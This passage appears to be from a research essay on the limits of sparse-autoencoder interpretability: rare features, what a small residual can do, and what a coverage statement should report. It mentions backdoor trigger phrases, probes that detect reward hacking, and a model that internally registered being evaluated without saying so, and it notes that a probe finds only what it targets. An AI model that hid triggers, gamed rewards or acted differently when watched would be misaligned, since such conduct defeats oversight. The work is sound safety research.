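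Rare features can still matter. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens will appear about a thousand times if a model processes a trillion tokens in use. If someone has trained a model to misbehave on a secret phrase, that phrase may not occur in the SAE's sample. Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted explanations that also hold for inputs unlike the training data. They warned against describing a model one narrow kind of text at a time. That approach does make features easier to separate, since features that occur together tend to have perpendicular directions.

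### What a small residual can do

The fifth premise is false if taken literally, because the model uses some of the residual, as Engels and colleagues found. A defender would say the residual need only be irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

A residual's small size does not by itself establish that an interpretation is complete. Suppose the activation vector has length 1 and the dictionary explains 95% of its squared length. The residual then has length √0.05, or about 0.22. A later neuron whose input weights have length 1 and point along the residual would receive an input of 0.22 from it. In 4,096 dimensions, a neuron with randomly directed weights of the same length typically receives only about 0.016 from the whole activation vector. The residual could thus drive the first neuron about 14 times as strongly as the full activations drive a typical one. This is the worst case, and a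 residual that behaved like random noise would have a much smaller effect.

The argument requires a bound on the influence of whatever the dictionary leaves out. Greenspan and colleagues propose to look for one using renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to average out fine detail and work out which details still matter at a larger scale. An SAE's size and sparsity already set a cutoff on how much detail it keeps. In their view, a good cutoff would match the finest scale at which the network has learned structure. Nobody yet has such a bound for a language model. In the meantime, researchers can restore the residual on the inputs they care about and see whether the behaviour changes, but this tests only those inputs.

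### Work that does not need a complete list

Many uses of interpretability don't depend on any of this. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. SAEs have done badly at acting on known concepts. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used an SAE's units did not beat classifiers that used the activations directly, and in another study with 500 concepts, prompting a model steered its output better than SAEs did. Peng and colleagues find the classification result unsurprising, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original.

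SAEs have done better when the researcher does not know the concept in advance, for example in finding out what makes people click on a headline. An incomplete list of features can still be useful for this. If one unit suggests a good hypothesis, researchers can test it on new data without the SAE, and the result does not depend on the units the SAE failed to learn.

Monitoring needs even less, because a monitor that reads one direction only has to tolerate the interference on that reading. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes of this kind for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on a task). In the running example with 100 active features, a single neuron with a strict cutoff missed only 2% of real occurrences.

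Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer method, which translates activations into text, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

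A short English description of the features active on a token must leave some out. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a complete description would take about 250 words for each token, even without the feature values.

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved towards work of this kind. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly tried to decompose models fully into interpretable components. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

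Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why. But Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while tools that turn activations into text are improving and already underlie monitors used at Anthropic. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

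These decisions show what two teams think is worth doing now, and do not prove that a complete list of features is impossible. The problems that nobody has named, which a complete list was supposed to find, could still go unnoticed, because a probe for reward hacking finds only reward hacking.

### What a coverage statement would have to report

A useful coverage statement would name the layer and the kind of text, and say how strong and how frequent a feature must be to count. It would then have to give:

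- **The decoder and its load.** An estimate of the number of active features, how it was obtained, and whether the resulting guarantee covers almost every pattern or every pattern.
- **Recovery of planted features, by frequency.** This is the most direct estimate of the share found, with the caveat that planted features may be easier to find than natural ones.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** The share of units that return with new random starting values, and what happens to them in a larger dictionary.
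- **Baselines.** The same scores for near-random dictionaries and for a model with random weights.
- **The residual.** Its share of the variance, and how much restoring it changes the particular behaviour at issue.
- **The size of the search.** If a perfect detector finds nothing in 8 billion independent tokens, a feature could still occur about once in 2.7 billion tokens of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

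In an invented example, a method might find 90% of planted features that occur at least once in 100,000 tokens of web text, and 20% of those that occur once in ten million. These figures would apply to one layer of one model, and there would be no estimate for rarer features.
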